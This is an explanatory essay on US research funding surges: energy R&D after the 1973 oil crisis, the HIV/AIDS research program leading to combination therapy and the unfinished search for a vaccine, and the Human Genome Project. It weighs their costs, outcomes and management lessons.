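Vice President Joe Biden revived the Apollo comparison in 2016 when he announced the Cancer Moonshot. As president in 2022, he gave it a measurable goal of cutting the cancer death rate by half within 25 years. That would require the rate to fall about twice as fast as it has since 1991.

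## US energy research after the 1973 oil crisis

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States, and fuel prices rose quickly. Until then, nearly all federal energy research had concerned nuclear power and fossil fuels. In 1975 the government gathered its energy research programs into a new agency, and in 1977 Congress merged that agency and about fifty other offices and programs into the Department of Energy (DOE). President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge Americans would face in their lifetimes, apart from preventing war.

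### The budget and the price of oil

The energy surge cost about $40 billion in 2008 dollars. Because inflation was high, annual funding peaked in real terms in 1979, a year before it peaked in nominal dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2016) puts the real peak at about $8 billion in 2014 dollars. By the late 1990s, annual funding had fallen to about $2 billion.

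Governments and companies tend to spend more on energy research when energy is expensive, according to *The Energy Innovation System* (Newell, 2011). The Iranian Revolution of 1979 raised oil prices again, but a recession then reduced demand, and by 1986 oil was cheap again.

The oil price only partly explains the changes in funding. DOE's budget for energy efficiency research fell by more than half between 1981 and 1982, well before oil reached its low. The Reagan administration wanted the government to pay for long-term research and leave product development to companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that energy research funding did not surge when oil became expensive again between 2004 and 2008, as it had in the 1970s.

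### Goals that conflicted

The energy program was supposed to make supplies secure, keep energy affordable and protect the environment, but progress on one goal could set back another. Coal was plentiful at home but dirty, and turning it into liquid fuel was expensive. The Cato Institute's *Hobbling Coal* complained that policymakers acted as if they could reach all their goals painlessly. It pointed out that the government could not expand domestic production and also hold down the price.

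NASA and the army had been the customers for their own inventions, so the Saturn V and the atomic bomb only had to work. A new fuel also had to compete with oil, whose price the US government did not control. Several DOE programs met their technical goals but produced little economic benefit, because nobody had a good reason to buy what they developed.

### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels are substitutes for oil and natural gas that can be made from coal or oil shale. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that industry considered too risky to build alone. Congress planned to provide up to $88 billion, with just under $20 billion available at first. The law required production equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and about two million by 1992.

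The economist Hans Landsberg explained in *The Death of Synfuels* (1986) why the 1987 target was unrealistic. It required finding sites for ten plants, each producing 50,000 barrels a day, and having them all run at full capacity within seven years. Nobody had built a plant that size, the technology was untested, and each plant would have cost $3.5–4.5 billion.

Newell reports that the corporation expected oil to reach $80 to $100 a barrel and synthetic fuel to cost $60, but oil fell below $20. Companies began pulling out when prices weakened in 1982. According to Resources' *Synfuels*, only two major plants were under construction at the start of 1983, and both had received government help before the corporation existed. Together they would produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 target.

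Technical faults kept a shale plant in Colorado from operating. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota turned coal into gas, but at too high a cost. Its owners had borrowed about $1.46 billion under a federal guarantee, according to GAO's *Impact of U.S. Synthetic Fuel Corporation's Proposed Financial Assistance* (1985). They defaulted in 1985 and left the Department of Energy with the plant. A smaller project in California, which made gas from coal and burned it to generate electricity, worked well. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a law abolishing the Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

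The government lost far less than $88 billion, partly because the corporation's price guarantees cost nothing unless a plant produced fuel. Newell puts its spending at several billion dollars. But the program did little for energy independence. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States imported 7.2 million barrels of oil a day in 1989, compared with 6 million in 1973.

The plants might have looked like sensible insurance if oil had reached $100 a barrel, so the fall in price alone is not a fair reason to condemn the program. The production target is harder to defend, because it made sense only if the price forecast was right. Landsberg thought the corporation should have aimed to learn about the technologies instead. A few plants testing different processes would have provided useful information at any oil price. He also thought abolishing the corporation could prove unwise,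 since the country might need synthetic fuels later.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

Work on the breeder reactor began long before the oil embargo. A breeder turns common uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it uses up its own fuel, so it needs much less uranium than an ordinary reactor. This appealed to officials as long as they expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and uranium to become scarce. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that the country would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008. In 2008 it had about 100 (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, 2009).

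President Nixon promised in 1971 to demonstrate a breeder reactor by 1980. The government and a group of electric utilities planned to build it on the Clinch River in Tennessee. The estimated cost rose from $699 million in 1972 to $1.7 billion in 1974 and over $4 billion in 1983. The utilities had agreed to pay a nearly fixed amount, so their share fell from more than a third to less than a tenth, and the government had to cover almost all of the increase.

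By the mid-1970s it was clear that demand for nuclear power would be much lower than expected. India's 1974 nuclear explosion, which used plutonium from a civilian program, had also raised a new security concern. Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in 1977, but Congress kept funding it. A 1982 study for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that the price of uranium would have to be nearly 18 times higher for the breeder to break even. Congress ended funding in October 1983, after the project had spent about $1.7 billion.

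The commission had also narrowed its options early. In 1972 Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed developing a different breeder that used molten salt, for $350 million over 11 years. The commission turned it down, partly because it wanted fewer designs to develop and partly because this one would breed less fuel. The Manhattan Project had pursued several routes at full scale because each month of delay mattered so much, whereas the commission committed the breeder program to one expensive route although it had decades to compare cheaper experiments.

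### Why large demonstrations were hard to stop

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and Banks, 1991) examines the politics of six federal technology programs, including the breeder reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. In an interview about the book (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen said that the Clinch River breeder reactor had subcontractors all over the country. Many members of Congress therefore had local jobs to protect. As costs grew, the program cut its smaller research projects to pay for the reactor.

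Large projects are harder to cancel than small ones, which gives researchers a reason to propose them and makes a surge less flexible. Cohen criticizes four of the six programs for continuing after evidence showed that the technology would probably not work as planned. She does not object to a project just because it fails commercially.

Six cases are too few to show how common this is, but similar evidence exists elsewhere in DOE. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) reviewed a program on magnetohydrodynamics, which generates electricity by passing hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic field. The program cost $1.02 billion in 1999 dollars. Congress provided nearly 45% of that between 1982 and 1993, although DOE asked for money only once in those years. The program produced no direct benefits and only limited knowledge.

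### A few cheap projects produced most of the measured benefit

At the request of Congress, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed 39 efficiency and fossil fuel programs that DOE had funded since 1978. The table shows, in 1999 dollars, the economic benefits that the committee could express in money.

| Programs | DOE cost | Economic benefit |
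|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator compressors | $1.6 million | $7 billion |
| Electronic ballasts for fluorescent lamps | $6 million | $15 billion |
| Heat-retaining window glass | $4 million | $8 billion |
| The 14 other efficiency programs examined | about $1.6 billion | about $0.4 billion |
| Fossil fuel programs, 1978–1986 | $6.0 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Fossil fuel programs, 1986–2000 | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

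The three technologies with the largest economic benefits cost DOE about $12 million, or 0.1% of the total cost, and produced nearly three quarters of the economic benefit. The other programs together cost about $12 billion and returned about $11 billion.

The National Research Council assumed that DOE had brought each efficient product to market five years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. For the window glass, this assumption cut the estimated benefit from $37 billion to $8 billion. The figures also include the contributions of manufacturers, utilities and regulators, which the committee could not separate from DOE's. Even if DOE deserved only 1% of the credit for the $30 billion, its share would still be $300 million, compared with the $12 million it spent.

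The electricity used by the average refrigerator quadrupled between 1947 and 1974, then fell by more than two thirds by 2001 through a combination of research, financial incentives and regulation. Research alone would probably have achieved much less. A DOE project costing about $775,000 helped demonstrate a full-featured model that used 60% less electricity than comparable ones, and another project produced better compressors. Utilities offered customers money to buy efficient models, and first California and then the federal government set increasingly strict standards.

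Public money had an obvious role in research on energy use in buildings, since no builder had more than 5% of the market and few did research. Landlords also had little reason to pay for equipment that would lower their tenants' bills. Oil companies and carmakers, by contrast, had large research budgets.

The table leaves out environmental benefits, which the committee valued at $60–90 billion. Most of that value came from a single program to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution from burning coal. With these benefits included, the programs together easily repaid their cost, but again because of very few successes.

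The committee argued that nobody could have predicted which projects would succeed, so DOE should fund a varied set and expect some to fail. That is a good argument for breadth but a weaker one for the size of the 1970s surge, because a much smaller budget could have paid for the three best efficiency projects. The National Research Council reports that from 1978 to 1981, over 73% of DOE's fossil fuel research money went to making liquid and gas fuels from coal and oil shale. Much of it paid for large demonstration plants built directly after laboratory-scale work. Many small projects would have given DOE more chances of a big success for the same money.

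### Shale gas and solar power

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in dense rock. DOE had been studying gas-bearing shales in the eastern United States since the 1970s, and the 2001 review listed this work among the programs that had already produced economic benefits. The industry was still small then, but shale has since become the main source of American natural gas.

DOE's shale gas research cost much less than its work on synthetic fuels. All of DOE's oil and gas programs received 14% of its fossil fuel research money from 1978 to 2000, and a third of that went to oil shale. The rest helped open up a large domestic source of fuel, which was also the goal of the synthetic fuels program. But companies later did much of the work of combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. We can't tell how much later shale gas would have come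 without DOE.

The 2001 review did not cover solar power. During the surge, the government funded solar research and was an early buyer of solar panels. Cohen counts the program as a technical success, though the industry was still small when she wrote. Newell cites a 1991 study by Pegram that also found significant benefits. The first modern solar cell, in 1954, converted 6% of sunlight into electricity, and by about 2010 the best commercial cells converted over 23%.

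Even then, solar electricity cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, much more than power from conventional plants. Panel prices have since fallen so far that solar is now among the cheapest sources of new electricity in many countries. Subsidies in Japan and Germany and mass production in China account for much of that fall. The American surge contributed to the early progress, but its returns after ten or twenty years were disappointing.

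### What the collapse cost

When funding stops, teams break up and their members take unwritten knowledge with them. *Sources and Consequences of Knowledge Depreciation* (Grubler and Nemet, 2012) estimates that industries comparable to energy typically lose 10% to 40% of their technical knowledge each year unless they replace it.

Suppose that knowledge fades by 20% a year and that two programs each spend $600 million. One spends $60 million a year for ten years, and the other spends $200 million a year for three years. At the end of the tenth year, the steady program still has knowledge that cost $268 million to acquire, while the short one has $102 million worth. Including adjustment costs would make the short program look even worse.

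The example overstates the harm if knowledge fades because something better has replaced it. Estimates that use patents mostly measure this kind of obsolescence, which would happen even with steady funding. The California wind industry is better evidence of real loss. Tax credits started a boom there in the early 1980s, which ended abruptly when the credits began to expire in the mid-1980s. Nemet found that what operators learned from experience lost half its value in less than three months. Bankruptcies were common, staff left, and few people wrote down what they had learned. Denmark, which had also invested early, became a leading maker of turbines.

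Written records can limit how much knowledge is lost when an industry stops building. In the 1980s, California built large plants that used the sun's heat to generate electricity. Nobody built another commercial one for 15 years, and the original builder went bankrupt. But national laboratories had studied the plants carefully, and their reports preserved much of the knowledge of how to design and run them.

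Margolis and Kammen (1999), in *Underinvestment*, warned that the cuts would probably reduce the energy industry's ability to innovate. Patent data provide some support for this. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports strong correlations between public research spending and patenting across several energy technologies. But the correlations do not show that the cuts caused patenting to fall, because cheap oil discourages both public research spending and patenting. Popp found that energy patenting rises when energy prices do, which suggests that some of the decline in patenting would have happened even if the government had not cut spending.

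Researchers are still trying to measure the effect of the funding. *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (Dugoua 2025) combines DOE's budget requests, the amounts Congress provided, and records of dissertations and patents. Such data can help test whether funding a technology leads more people to train in it. The 2001 review put no dollar value on new knowledge, so its figures could understate both what the surge achieved and what the country lost when the funding ended.

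## HIV/AIDS research and the arrival of combination therapy

In mid-1981 American doctors described a new disease, later named AIDS, that destroyed the immune system and usually killed within a few years. Annual American deaths from AIDS fell from about 43,000 in 1995 to about 16,500 in 1997, largely because doctors had begun to prescribe three drugs together. Researchers have been trying to make a vaccine since the mid-1980s but still do not have one that works.

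### Congress and the AIDS budget

When AIDS appeared, inflation was eroding the NIH's budget, and the agency first paid for AIDS research with money from other work. Congress added new money in July 1983. From 1986 it set aside funds for AIDS in the NIH's regular budget, and AIDS spending then grew by 81% to 111% a year for three years, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991).

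The federal totals in the table come from Steckel's *Federal expenditures for HIV research, education, prevention, medical care, and cash assistance*. The NIH figures from 1991 onward come from Johnson's *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (1998), and the earlier NIH figures come from the Institute of Medicine.

| Year | All federal AIDS research ($ million) | NIH AIDS spending ($ million) |
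|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 4 | 3 |
| 1983 | 24 | 22 |
| 1984 | 47 | 44 |
| 1985 | 84 | 64 |
| 1986 | 193 | 135 |
| 1987 | 344 | 261 |
| 1988 | 659 | 473 |
| 1989 | 937 | 602 |
| 1990 | 1,142 | 741 |
| 1991 | 1,275 | 807 |
| 1992 | 1,311 | 1,047 |
| 1993 | 1,361 | 1,071 |
| 1994 | 1,561 | 1,296 |
| 1995 | 1,589 | 1,334 |
| 1996 | 1,653 | 1,411 |

Federal research spending over the fifteen years came to $12.2 billion. The annual amount rose nearly fourteenfold between 1985 and 1990, then only 45% in the next six years. (The NIH's jump in 1992 came partly from absorbing institutes that had belonged to another agency.)

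People with AIDS and their allies lobbied for this money and then for a say in how the NIH spent it. ACT UP, an activist group founded in New York in 1987, protested at government agencies to demand faster trials and wider access to experimental drugs. In 1992 some of its members formed the Treatment Action Group. For the group's *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), activists read summaries of projects across the whole $800 million program, which included 2,625 outside grants and contracts.

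In *HIV Vaccine Development*, Shapiro (2020), an NIH official, writes that HIV drugs would not have arrived so quickly without pressure from gay men, and from these two groups in particular. The groups can't have started the surge, since Congress was already setting money aside before ACT UP existed. They may have done more to keep the budget growing and to change how researchers ran trials.

### More money than people to manage it

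The NIH had plenty of AIDS money by 1986 but too few people to manage it. Its new Division of AIDS had four staff members for programs worth $52 million that year, and 42 for programs worth $203 million in 1988. Staff typically worked eighty-hour weeks, and a third of them left each year. The White House budget office limited how many people the NIH could employ, regardless of how much money Congress gave it.

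The surge does not seem to have taken much money from other medical research. The Institute of Medicine found that Congress and the NIH treated the AIDS budget separately until 1989, and saw little reason to think the funds would otherwise have gone to other diseases. But the surge did take staff from other work. Only nine of the 235 NIH staff positions assigned to AIDS in 1986 were new.

Good proposals were also scarce, because hardly any scientists specialized in AIDS. The NIH funded some applications that reviewers had scored relatively poorly, and in 1986 it spent over half of its AIDS money on contracts. By 1989 AIDS applications scored about as well as other applications. The return on an extra dollar may therefore have risen for a few years, as the money drew in scientists who could use it well.

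In 1991 the Institute of Medicine's committee thought the NIH could make good use of up to 25% more funding for AIDS research. Reviewers were rating about 37% of AIDS applications as excellent or outstanding, but the NIH had money for only about 25% of applications. Committees of scientists tend to favor more research funding, but these scores suggest that the program still had good projects to fund.

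### AZT and its limits

Scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolated the virus now called HIV in 1983, and National Cancer Institute scientists showed in 1984 that it caused AIDS. They could move quickly because of earlier research on cancer viruses, which had also led to the discovery of reverse transcriptase. HIV needs this enzyme to infect new cells, so a drug that blocks the enzyme can protect uninfected cells.

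Jerome Horwitz made AZT, also called zidovudine, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, with funding from the National Cancer Institute (NCI), but it didn't work against cancer. In 1985, scientists at NCI and the company Burroughs Wellcome found that it stopped HIV in the laboratory. In the main trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. Monitors stopped the trial in September 1986, when 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in March 1987, less than two years after the first patient took it.

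The benefit of AZT didn't last. The Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France enrolled 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half started AZT immediately, and the others waited until they became ill. After three years, 92% of those who started immediately and 94% of those who waited were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why three drugs work when one fails

HIV makes many copying errors, and some of them produce a virus that a drug can't stop. Suppose that resistance to each drug requires one particular error, which happens about 3 times in every 100,000 copies. An untreated patient produces around 10 billion new viruses a day. The expected number of new viruses a day that resist all of n drugs is then

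10,000,000,000 × (0.00003)^n

For one drug, this gives 300,000 resistant viruses a day, so resistance exists before treatment begins. For two drugs it gives nine a day, and for three it gives 0.00027, or about one every ten years. A single drug kills the viruses that compete with the resistant ones, which then multiply. With three drugs, there is probably no virus resistant to all of them. The combination also reduces the number of copies made, so further copying errors are rarer.

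This calculation is only a rough guide. Most new viruses never infect a cell, and some drugs fail only after several errors, but a single error can sometimes defeat two similar drugs. It also assumes that the patient starts all three drugs together. Taking them one after another can let the virus become resistant to each in turn. Many patients in 1996 had already taken AZT alone for a year or more, so their virus often resisted it and their odds were closer to those for two drugs.

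In 1995 two large trials showed that AZT combined with another drug of the same type kept patients alive longer than AZT alone. To do much better, doctors needed a drug that attacked HIV in a different way.

### Protease inhibitors

HIV makes many of its proteins as long chains, which an enzyme called protease cuts into working parts. In 1988 scientists at the drug company Merck showed that a virus with a disabled protease could not infect cells. In 1989 teams at Merck and NCI separately published the enzyme's three-dimensional structure, which helped chemists design molecules to block its cutting site. Several companies had also worked on a similar human enzyme that affects blood pressure. Between December 1995 and March 1996 the FDA approved the first three protease inhibitors, from Roche, Abbott and Merck.

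Merck tested its drug indinavir in 97 patients who had already taken AZT. The researchers measured viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. After 24 weeks, it had fallen below 500 copies per milliliter in 90% of the patients tested who took indinavir with AZT and lamivudine, a drug of the same type as AZT. The same was true of 43% of those who took indinavir alone and none of those who took only AZT and lamivudine.

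This trial was too small to show whether patients lived longer. A larger trial, ACTG 320, tested that directly, as Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) reported in *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir*. It enrolled 1,156 patients who had taken AZT and had no more than 200 CD4 cells per cubic millimeter of blood. CD4 cells are white blood cells that direct the immune response, and HIV destroys them. All the patients received lamivudine with AZT or a similar drug, and were randomly assigned to also receive either indinavir or a placebo.

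| Outcome, median follow-up 38 weeks | Two drugs | Three drugs |
|---|---|---|
| New AIDS illness or death | 63 of 579 (11%) | 33 of 577 (6%) |
| Death | 18 (3.1%) | 8 (1.4%) |
| Average gain in CD4 cells at 40 weeks | 40 | 121 |

The trial's monitors stopped it in February 1997, before it reached its planned 1,750 patients. The result for illness or death combined is reliable, but the result for death alone is based on 26 deaths, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

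Deaths nationwide fell far more than this short trial could show. Death certificates listed HIV as the cause of about 43,100 American deaths in 1995, 31,100 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997. New infections had peaked in the 1980s, so deaths might have leveled off anyway, but probably not so suddenly. Frank Palella and colleagues followed clinic patients with very low CD4 counts and found that deaths fell from 29 per 100 patients a year in early 1995 to 9 by mid-1997. A fall in new infections can't explain that decline, since these patients already had advanced disease.

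Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many years sooner combination therapy arrived because of the surge, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what an earlier arrival was worth. The United States had about 26,600 fewer deaths from HIV in 1997 than in 1995. If the surge brought the therapy forward by one year, federal research cost about $460,000 for each American death prevented or postponed, and if it brought it forward by three years, about $150,000. Both figures count all the federal research money as part of the surge and leave out company spending, benefits abroad and later discoveries.

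### Viral load as a substitute for survival

Testing a drug by waiting for patients to die is slow and terrible, so researchers looked for a blood measurement that could predict survival. The CD4 count was the obvious candidate because patients with fewer CD4 cells died sooner. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, didanosine, largely because it raised the count.

The Concorde trial showed the danger of using CD4 counts to stand in for survival. Patients who started AZT immediately had higher counts throughout the trial, but they did not live longer. Even if a measurement predicts who will die, it can stand in for survival only if treatment changes it in a way that matches the change in survival.

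In 1996, John Mellors and colleagues reported that viral load predicted death from HIV infection better than the CD4 count did. They measured viral load in stored blood from 180 infected men whom researchers had followed for about ten years. About 5% of the men in the quarter with the lowest viral load died within five years, compared with about half of those in the quarter with the highest.

In 1997 scientists from government, universities and companies combined results from more than 5,000 patients in several trials and found that larger and longer-lasting drops in viral load went with a lower risk of illness and death. In ACTG 320, Hammer and colleagues measured viral load in 190 randomly chosen patients and found that it tracked the clinical results. The FDA then began to grant full approval to drugs that kept viral load down for about a year.

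Merck needed only 97 patients and 24 weeks to show that three drugs suppressed the virus better than two, while ACTG 320 needed over a thousand patients to show that they also prevented illness. Trials like ACTG 320 were also becoming difficult to run. In its two-drug group, 28% of patients stopped treatment early, compared with 12% in the three-drug group. Many of those who quit by choice wanted a protease inhibitor or were worried by viral load results they had got elsewhere.

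Viral load does not measure a drug's harm to the patient. Stavudine, which some patients in ACTG 320 took in place of AZT, suppressed the virus but often damaged nerves and caused disfiguring fat loss. Doctors in rich countries later stopped using it.

### Public money, companies and the Levine review

Public money paid for NCI's early work on AZT, the long-term study that supplied Mellors with blood samples, and much of the basic research on HIV. NIH scientists developed didanosine, and publicly funded researchers at Yale discovered that stavudine worked against HIV. Companies did most of the work of designing protease inhibitors and making them in quantity, although Abbott began its project with an NIH grant of about $3.5 million. The government's trial network ran ACTG 320, and four of the trial paper's authors worked for drug companies.

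The companies would probably have looked for HIV drugs without the surge, because they could expect many paying customers. But they would have known less about the virus and had fewer places to test their drugs. The surge's effect on when combination therapy arrived therefore depends on how long companies would have taken to fill those gaps, if they filled them at all.

In March 1996, the month the FDA approved the second and third protease inhibitors, a panel of more than 100 outside experts led by the biologist Arnold Levine published a review of the NIH's $1.4 billion AIDS program. According to the NIH (1996), the panel found substantial progress but recommended doubling the share of money for projects that scientists themselves had proposed and running adult trials through a single network.

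The review's panel on clinical trials was harsher. The activist Spencer Cox, a panel member, described its findings in *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One*. The panel judged that only about half of the roughly $250 million the NIH spent on trials each year paid for high-quality research on AIDS treatments. A quarter went to studies that were badly designed or hard to justify, and a quarter to work that had little to do with AIDS. Cox's examples include an $11 million study that too many patients dropped out of and a trial of a drug that had already failed in fourteen others.

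At least seven NIH institutes had built twelve overlapping trial networks. One network, run by the eye institute, studied a viral infection that blinds AIDS patients but did not measure the virus elsewhere in the body, where it could kill them. The parallel funding was duplicative rather than useful because the networks were mostly not testing competing approaches to the same goal.

By the panel's count, the NIH was misspending a large part of its trials budget just before combination therapy transformed treatment. A few successes can repay the cost of a wasteful program, as they did in energy research, but they don't excuse the waste, because better trials might have produced useful results sooner.

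### The vaccine that did not come

In 1984 the US health secretary predicted that an HIV vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* records that the first trial began on schedule, in Zaire in 1986, but forty years later no vaccine has reliably protected people from the virus.

Vaccine research started with less public money than drug research. According to Shapiro, the NIH at first left vaccines almost entirely to companies because making one looked like a routine application of known methods. In 1990 the agency spent about 10% of its AIDS money on vaccines and 40% on treatments. Vaccine funding later became large, and in 2024 alone the NIH spent about $591 million on vaccines and related ways of preventing HIV through the immune system, according to *Charting the Path Forward for HIV Immune-Based Prevention* (Hutter, D'Souza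 and colleagues, 2026).

Scientists usually design a vaccine by studying people who recovered from the disease and imitating their immune response. HIV researchers had no such model because nobody was known to have cleared the virus naturally. HIV also varies enormously from person to person because of the same copying errors that make it resistant to single drugs. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that the most conspicuous parts of the virus vary the most and act as decoys, so antibodies against them work on few other strains. Early testing is also harder because HIV does not multiply in mice or other small laboratory animals.

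The main large trials were discouraging.

- **Step and Phambili** tested a Merck vaccine meant to train immune cells to kill infected cells. In 2007 researchers found that it did not work and might have increased the risk of infection in some people.
- **RV144**, in Thailand, reported in 2009 that a combination of two vaccines had reduced infections by 31%.
- **HVTN 702** tested a version of the Thai combination redesigned for South Africa. Researchers stopped the trial early because the vaccine had no effect.
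- **Imbokodo and Mosaico** tested newer vaccines designed to cover more strains. They did not protect people either.

Vaccine researchers had as clear a goal as treatment researchers, but they had no equivalent of viral load. Hutter and colleagues note that there is still no validated measurement of the immune response that shows whether an HIV vaccine will protect someone. The only way to find out is to vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to become infected. The RV144 trial followed more than 16,000 volunteers for about three years, and its result was based on 51 infections among vaccinated people and 74 among the rest.

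More funding alone could not guarantee an HIV vaccine, because nobody was sure which research would supply the missing knowledge. The Levine review recommended more basic immunology in 1996, and scientists at an NIH meeting gave much the same advice in 2008, after the Merck vaccine failed. The NIH responded by funding both large research centers and many small projects. This work has given vaccine researchers a better target, antibodies that block many strains of HIV. Some people with HIV slowly develop these antibodies, and infusions of one of them have prevented infection by strains sensitive to it. Vaccines can now activate some of the rare cells that might eventually make such antibodies, but no series of injections has yet provided consistent protection.

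### Prevention drugs and cuts to research

Drugs have come closer than vaccines to preventing infection. Gilead's lenacapavir, which interferes with the shell around HIV's genetic material, is injected only twice a year. In a trial that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it became infected. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025.

Lenacapavir's success in preventing HIV has weakened one reason for wanting a vaccine, but not removed it. The drug costs more than $28,000 a year in the United States, and fewer than 1% of the people worldwide who could benefit are using it. It also makes vaccines harder to test, because researchers have to offer volunteers effective prevention. Fewer volunteers then become infected, so a trial needs many more of them.

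In May 2025 the NIH told the two main academic groups working on HIV vaccines, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that it would not renew their funding. *New US HIV research plan* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 AIDS research plan favors studies of how to deliver existing tools over basic and clinical science. This focus could save many lives, since most people who need the existing preventive drugs don't take them, but it would not fill the gaps in knowledge that have held back a vaccine.

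The same month, the NIH told its four HIV trial networks, including the one for vaccines, to hold off on new studies they could not finish by November 2027. The networks receive more than $300 million a year, according to Positively Aware's *HIV advocates sound alarm as NIH hits ‘pause’*. On 20 November, after months of delay and a campaign by activists, the NIH invited applications for the networks' next round of funding, as Treatment Action Group's *TAG Scores a Big Win in Our Fight to Save AIDS Research* (2026) reports.

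## The Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003

The human genome is a person's complete set of DNA, a sequence of about three billion chemical units called bases. The four kinds of base are written A, C, G and T, and their order determines which proteins a cell can make. In October 1990 the US government formally began a 15-year project to read the whole sequence. The international group of laboratories doing the work declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early.

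### The proposal and its opponents

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the human genome in 1985. Many people thought the idea crazy or premature, according to *The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 account by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the officials who managed the work. Charles DeLisi of the Department of Energy, which studied how radiation damages DNA, began funding the effort in 1986. An early estimate put the cost at about $100 million. In 1988 a National Research Council committee recommended spending about $200 million a year for fifteen years, or roughly $1 per base.

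Some biologists objected that only a small part of the genome codes for proteins, so most of the sequence would reveal little. Martin Rechsteiner called the project "bad science", according to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology. Others feared that Congress would pay for it by cutting the small grants that supported most academic biologists. The proposed $200 million was about 3% of federal spending on biology, but it was more than twice what the government spent on genetics.

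By fiscal year 1988, genome research had its own line in the budgets of both the Department of Energy and the NIH, but we can't tell from this whether the money would otherwise have gone to small grants. The concern that genome research was displacing small grants probably mattered less after 1998, when the NIH's whole budget began to grow quickly.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* shows that American funding for the project rose from $28 million in 1988 to $135 million in 1991, and then by about 10% a year to $437 million in 2003. The total was $3.8 billion. Only a small fraction of the money went to sequencing the human genome. It also paid for work on mice, flies and yeast, for new technology, and for studies of ethical and legal questions.

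### Counting progress in bases

No machine could read a whole chromosome from end to end, so the laboratories worked in steps.

1. They cut the genome into large overlapping pieces, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and worked out where each one belonged.
2. They broke each large piece at random into small fragments.
3. They copied each fragment many times, adding a few altered bases that stopped the copying wherever they were inserted. Each kind of altered base carried its own dye.
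4. They sorted the copies by length with an electric current. The colors of the dyes, from the shortest copy to the longest, gave the order of about 500 bases.
5. A computer matched the overlapping ends of these reads and joined them together.

Because the fragments are random, some parts of the genome turn up many times and others not at all. If a laboratory reads c times as many bases as the genome contains, it misses a share of about e^(−c). Reading the equivalent of one genome misses 37%, reading two misses 14%, and reading six misses 0.25%. Reading six requires 18 billion bases, or 36 million reads. The first pass covers 63% of the genome, while the sixth adds only 0.4 percentage points. Planners could calculate these steeply diminishing returns before they spent the money.

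Laboratories could sequence different regions of the genome without waiting for one another, and a failure in one region did not hold up the rest. NIH staff received weekly reports of how many finished bases each center had submitted, and centers rechecked random samples of each other's work. The NIH then gave more money to centers that sequenced quickly and cheaply, and phased out others. Budget figures in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, show that the three largest centers' share of the NIH's sequencing money rose from 65% in 1998 to 83% in 1999.

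Sequencing methods already worked when the genome project began, and the main obstacle was their cost. A sequencing center that doubled its machines and trained staff could therefore expect roughly twice as much sequence. Extra money was less certain to produce results in cancer or vaccine research, where a program with double the budget might only test twice as many wrong ideas.

The project could absorb money only so fast. Its planners spent the early years on maps and better methods because sequencing at 1990 prices would have been wasteful. Collins and his colleagues found that attempts to raise a center's output more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed.

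By the end, the project had beaten its main targets.

| Measure | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Finished bases per year | 500 million | 1,400 million |
| Cost per finished base | 25 cents | 9 cents |
| Share of gene-containing regions finished | 95% | 98% |
| Common single-base differences between people mapped | 100,000 | 3.7 million |

The planners revised their goals in 1993 and 1998, so beating those goals is weaker evidence of success than beating a target fixed in 1990. But the cost of sequencing did fall well below the dollar per base in the original plan.

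### Celera and the early finish

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. Celera skipped the mapping step and instead broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced the fragments, and relied on computers to put them in order.

In autumn 1998, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In February 1999, when its laboratories had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part, proposed finishing the draft in spring 2000, which required raising output about tenfold within months. The new sequencing machines worked poorly at first, but by January 2000 the project's 20 centers were reading 1,000 bases a second. In the mid-1980s, the best-equipped laboratories had needed a day to read that many. Celera and the public project announced their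 drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. Celera then stopped work on the sequence, while the public laboratories continued filling gaps and correcting errors.

The budget is good evidence that rivalry with Celera mattered. American funding for the whole project rose by only 4% between 1998 and 1999, but the NIH's spending on sequencing centers rose from $71 million to $130 million as the agency moved money from other genome work. Fear of losing to Celera could explain that shift. Collins and his colleagues acknowledge that Celera's arrival raised the prospect of a genome available only to paying subscribers.

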